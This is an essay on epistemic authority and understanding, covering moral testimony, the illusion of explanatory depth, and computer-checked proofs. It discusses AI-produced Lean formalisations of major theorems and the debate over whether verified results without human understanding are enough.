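Christoph Jäger argues against preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. He says that if you discard your reasons, you also lose understanding, because you give up your grasp of how they bear on the question. Defenders of preemption answer that you may keep the reasons, as long as you don't rest your belief on them.

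That answer works when you and the authority agree. A student who has done a sum can check it against the answers at the back of the textbook. If the book is far more reliable than she is, she may base all her confidence on it and still know how to do the sum. Philosophy, et cetera's *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues that an expert's support needn't damage moral understanding you already have. It may protect that understanding by removing doubts that would have led you to change your mind wrongly.

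The answer works less well when the authority contradicts you. If the student got a different sum, her working leads to the wrong number, and keeping it doesn't help her see why the right number is right. She needs someone to find her mistake. Jäger wants authorities to give this kind of help, and in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* he calls his alternative to preemption "Socratic".

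Sara, the pupil who hears that two events may be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, shows the difference. She can accept this on Einstein's word and set her everyday experience aside. Or her teacher can show her why her experience misled her. Suppose lamps at the two ends of a 100-metre train flash at the same moment for the passengers, while the train passes a platform at 30 metres a second. For someone on the platform, the flashes are separated by

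(30 × 100) ÷ 300,000,000² seconds

where 300,000,000 is the speed of light in metres per second. That is about three hundred-trillionths of a second, far too short for anyone to notice. Sara may be no surer of Einstein's claim than before, but she now knows why it seemed wrong, and she could work out that a much faster train would make a bigger difference.

Explaining takes time, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient has to choose what to explain. An explanation is most useful to people who will have to deal with new situations alone, so a patient who will take tablets for years has more use for an explanation than someone who needs a single injection.

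### Whether eating meat is wrong

If a friend you consider wise tells you that eating meat is wrong, you might believe her and give it up without asking why. Many philosophers find this odd, though nobody would object if you took her word that animals can suffer. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you can plainly learn from a friend that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that you can learn just from her word that eating its grilled beef is wrong.

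Sarah McGrath calls this oddness a datum, a fact that a theory of morality has to accommodate. It is a particular problem for anyone who thinks moral facts are as objective as other facts, because it's then hard to see why a reliable friend could pass on one kind but not the other.

Hills argues that if there are no moral facts to pass on, you should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who refuse to defer to others about eating meat think it important to make up their own minds. McGrath and others argue that moral experts are hard to find. Hills replies that you only need someone who is right about the question at hand, not about every moral question, and that doubts about other people's moral judgement apply to your own as well.

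1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) suggests that deferring to a friend about whether eating meat is wrong seems odd because you can work out the answer as well as she can. That is a reason not to adopt her view automatically, but not a reason to ignore it, since disagreement from an equally good judge should make you less sure of your own answer.

Hills argues that understanding matters for acting well. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He means well and does nothing wrong, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right. Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that if a doctor has good evidence that a medicine will work, the doctor's advice gives you a good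 reason to take it, and that acting on moral advice could deserve credit in the same way. Hills answers that this makes it hard to say what the doctor has that you lack.

Howell argues that the problem lies in the believer's character. Someone who believes on another person's word that he should give to the needy may feel no inclination to give, and the belief may be unconnected to his other beliefs. But as Hills points out, people who reach moral beliefs by themselves can have the same problem, and accepting a true belief may be the first step towards connecting it to one's other beliefs.

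Paulina Sliwa doubts that there is anything to explain. In some of the standard examples, people need to be told that killing the innocent is wrong, and it disturbs us that they didn't know. In others, such as the meat example, the question is so controversial that we can't reasonably expect to find a reliable adviser. And some people who ask for moral advice seem to be dodging responsibility.

We can test Sliwa's explanation with an example that lacks these features. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. The women around him are better at it. When they say that a man who wants to join their group is sexist, Jones thinks Peter should believe them even if he can't see why. Few people would find that odd, which suggests that Sliwa is right about much of the puzzle.

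Peter still lacks understanding, so he will have to ask again about the next applicant. Likewise, if you gave up meat purely on your friend's word, you wouldn't know what to think about oysters, or about meat grown from cells in a factory. But rejecting her word would not have given you that understanding either. The sensible course is to accept a reliable person's judgement and then ask for the reasons.

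Even a full set of reasons may not be enough for moral understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A person who has been bullied may recognise cruelty at once but explain it badly.

### Mistaking access for understanding

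People often don't notice that they lack understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how some of them worked, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people had discovered gaps they hadn't suspected. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent when people judged how well they knew the plots of films or how to carry out a familiar procedure, so general overconfidence can't fully explain it.

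Part of the illusion may come from living among people who do understand. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented scientific discoveries, such as a glowing rock. Some read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others read that they had not. Nobody saw an explanation, yet people rated their own understanding higher when they thought scientists had one. This didn't happen when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret, so people seem to have counted knowledge they could access as partly their own.

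A person who says she understands how her thyroid works may mean that she could easily find out, and for many purposes that is enough. That doesn't help her when she has to act before she can ask, or doesn't realise there is anything to ask about.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI may come to believe they understand more than they do, but they didn't test this with an experiment. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues later had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier sample without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The study didn't measure how much they understood, which the researchers could have tested by asking them similar questions without the chatbot.

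Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also works as a remedy. The patient can try to explain to her sister, without looking anything up, why she has to keep taking the tablets. If she gets stuck, she will know what to ask the doctor.

### A proof that nobody could read

In mathematics, believing and understanding used to seem inseparable, because a proof is supposed to let any competent reader see for herself why a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken challenged this with a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

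Appel and Haken began their proof of the four colour theorem by supposing that some maps need five colours, and took the smallest of them. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that a map needing five colours that contains any of these arrangements can be shrunk to a smaller map that still needs five. But they had started with the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours. They ran a computer for more than 1,000 hours to check all the arrangements, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

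The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what mathematicians counted as a proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but nobody could survey this one. He imagined a community on Mars that reveres a mathematical genius named Simon. After proving many theorems in the usual way, Simon starts justifying some results with only the words "Simon says", and the others accept this as proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, but is better because we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

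On Tymoczko's account, people believe the four-colour theorem partly because of what they know about a source, as the evidence-first view requires. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, and that a proof nobody can survey may still be a proof. Both can be right, since Teller's point is about what a proof is and Tymoczko's strongest point is about how people know that a proof exists.

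Mathematicians also depended on each other's word long before they used computers. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Like Hardwig's physicists, anyone who relied on it was trusting colleagues for most of the work.

### What a proof checker leaves to trust

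A proof checker reduces how much people have to take on trust. In Lean, for example, a person writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It applies the same rules whether the author is a famous professor, a crank or an AI system. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. This is a strong example of Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority.

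We still have to trust the kernel, which may contain a mistake that lets a false proof through, and Lean has had one such mistake. But checking one program that thousands of people use and inspect is much easier than checking every proof it is given, and a second kernel written by different programmers would provide a nearly independent test.

The harder problem is stating the theorem correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

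An error that made a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem false would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If someone wrote "n = 3" instead of "n greater than 2", the proof checker Lean would accept a proof of that case alone, which Leonhard Euler settled more than two centuries ago. Lean would have checked the proof correctly, but a reader who didn't understand the statement would think the whole theorem had been proved.

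### Three results from 2026

AI systems made it possible to check very long proofs this way. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The following month, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* did the same for the classification of finite simple groups.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
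|---|---|---|
| Length of the original proof | 129 pages | about 15,000 pages |
| Time the AI agents took | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |

Anthropic asked Buzzard, who was leading a separate effort to formalise Fermat's theorem, to look at its code, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen Lean accept it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and Lean accepted the proof on that machine. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 AI agents later reproduced the proof. This is an interesting test of the agents, but it adds almost no evidence for the theorem, because Lean had already checked the proof.

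The work on finite groups showed that experts can approve a proof that is wrong in places. Axiom found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and other small errors. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took a different route around the problem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So people who had accepted the classification on the experts' word were right, although part of the argument the experts relied on was faulty.

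The list of groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's proof works. A working proof is evidence because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had left one out, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so human readers are most useful for catching that kind of mistake.

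In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had code. This is only weak evidence that checking proofs in Lean prevents such errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. If a single mistake affected all three, the coincidence is even less surprising.

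Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every paper's main theorem. But someone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result" would be wrong about roughly one result in eight, even if the remaining statements are all correct.

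### Whether a checked result is enough

Suppose the statement is right and Lean has accepted the proof, but nobody understands it. Tao thinks mathematicians may soon have a major theorem like this. They would be more certain of its truth than they are of most published work, but unable to explain why it is true.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in September 2026 that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a sign of it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, their declaration posted by Tao (2026), had more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem usually had a new idea, and others then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark can produce a solution without the new idea or the simpler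 explanations. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Hills's list helps identify what is missing when someone believes without understanding. A mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true can use it in her own proofs, but she can't adapt the method of its proof to a related problem. Having the complete proof on her screen doesn't change this if it is 13 million lines long.

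Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends machine-checked results in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, he argues, so a machine-checked theorem is just another tool. Finding one's position at sea was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that satellite navigation now solves it for people with no expertise. If discovering mathematical truths is valuable whether or not anyone can understand them, then a checked result has that value too. Nguyen's employer builds such systems, so his predictions call for caution, but readers can judge this argument for themselves.

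He is right about people who only need the answer. An engineer who uses a theorem to show that a design is safe loses little by not understanding the proof, just as a sailor can navigate by satellite without understanding how satellites work. But someone has to understand satellites to repair them or design new ones. The medallists are talking about the people who need to understand mathematics to correct and extend it. Something convenient for users could harm these people if it removed their reasons to train.

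Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that understanding is the one right goal. He says that some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems, while others value solving problems mainly as a means to understanding, and that the subject has benefited from having both. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears with Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become very good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them.

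According to Tao, AI-written proofs currently often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. Better writing might not solve this. Human authors tend to reveal which steps they found hard, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. A smooth proof without these signs could be easy to read but hard to learn from. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have a related worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They favour a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into a form that computers can check, but expect lasting damage if people rush it.

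Even an excellent explanation leaves the learner something to do. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next differences were all the same (6, 6). He got no closer to proving the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. A computer-checked proof doesn't stop a child from doing this, but the medallists fear that fewer people will do it once a machine can give them the answer.
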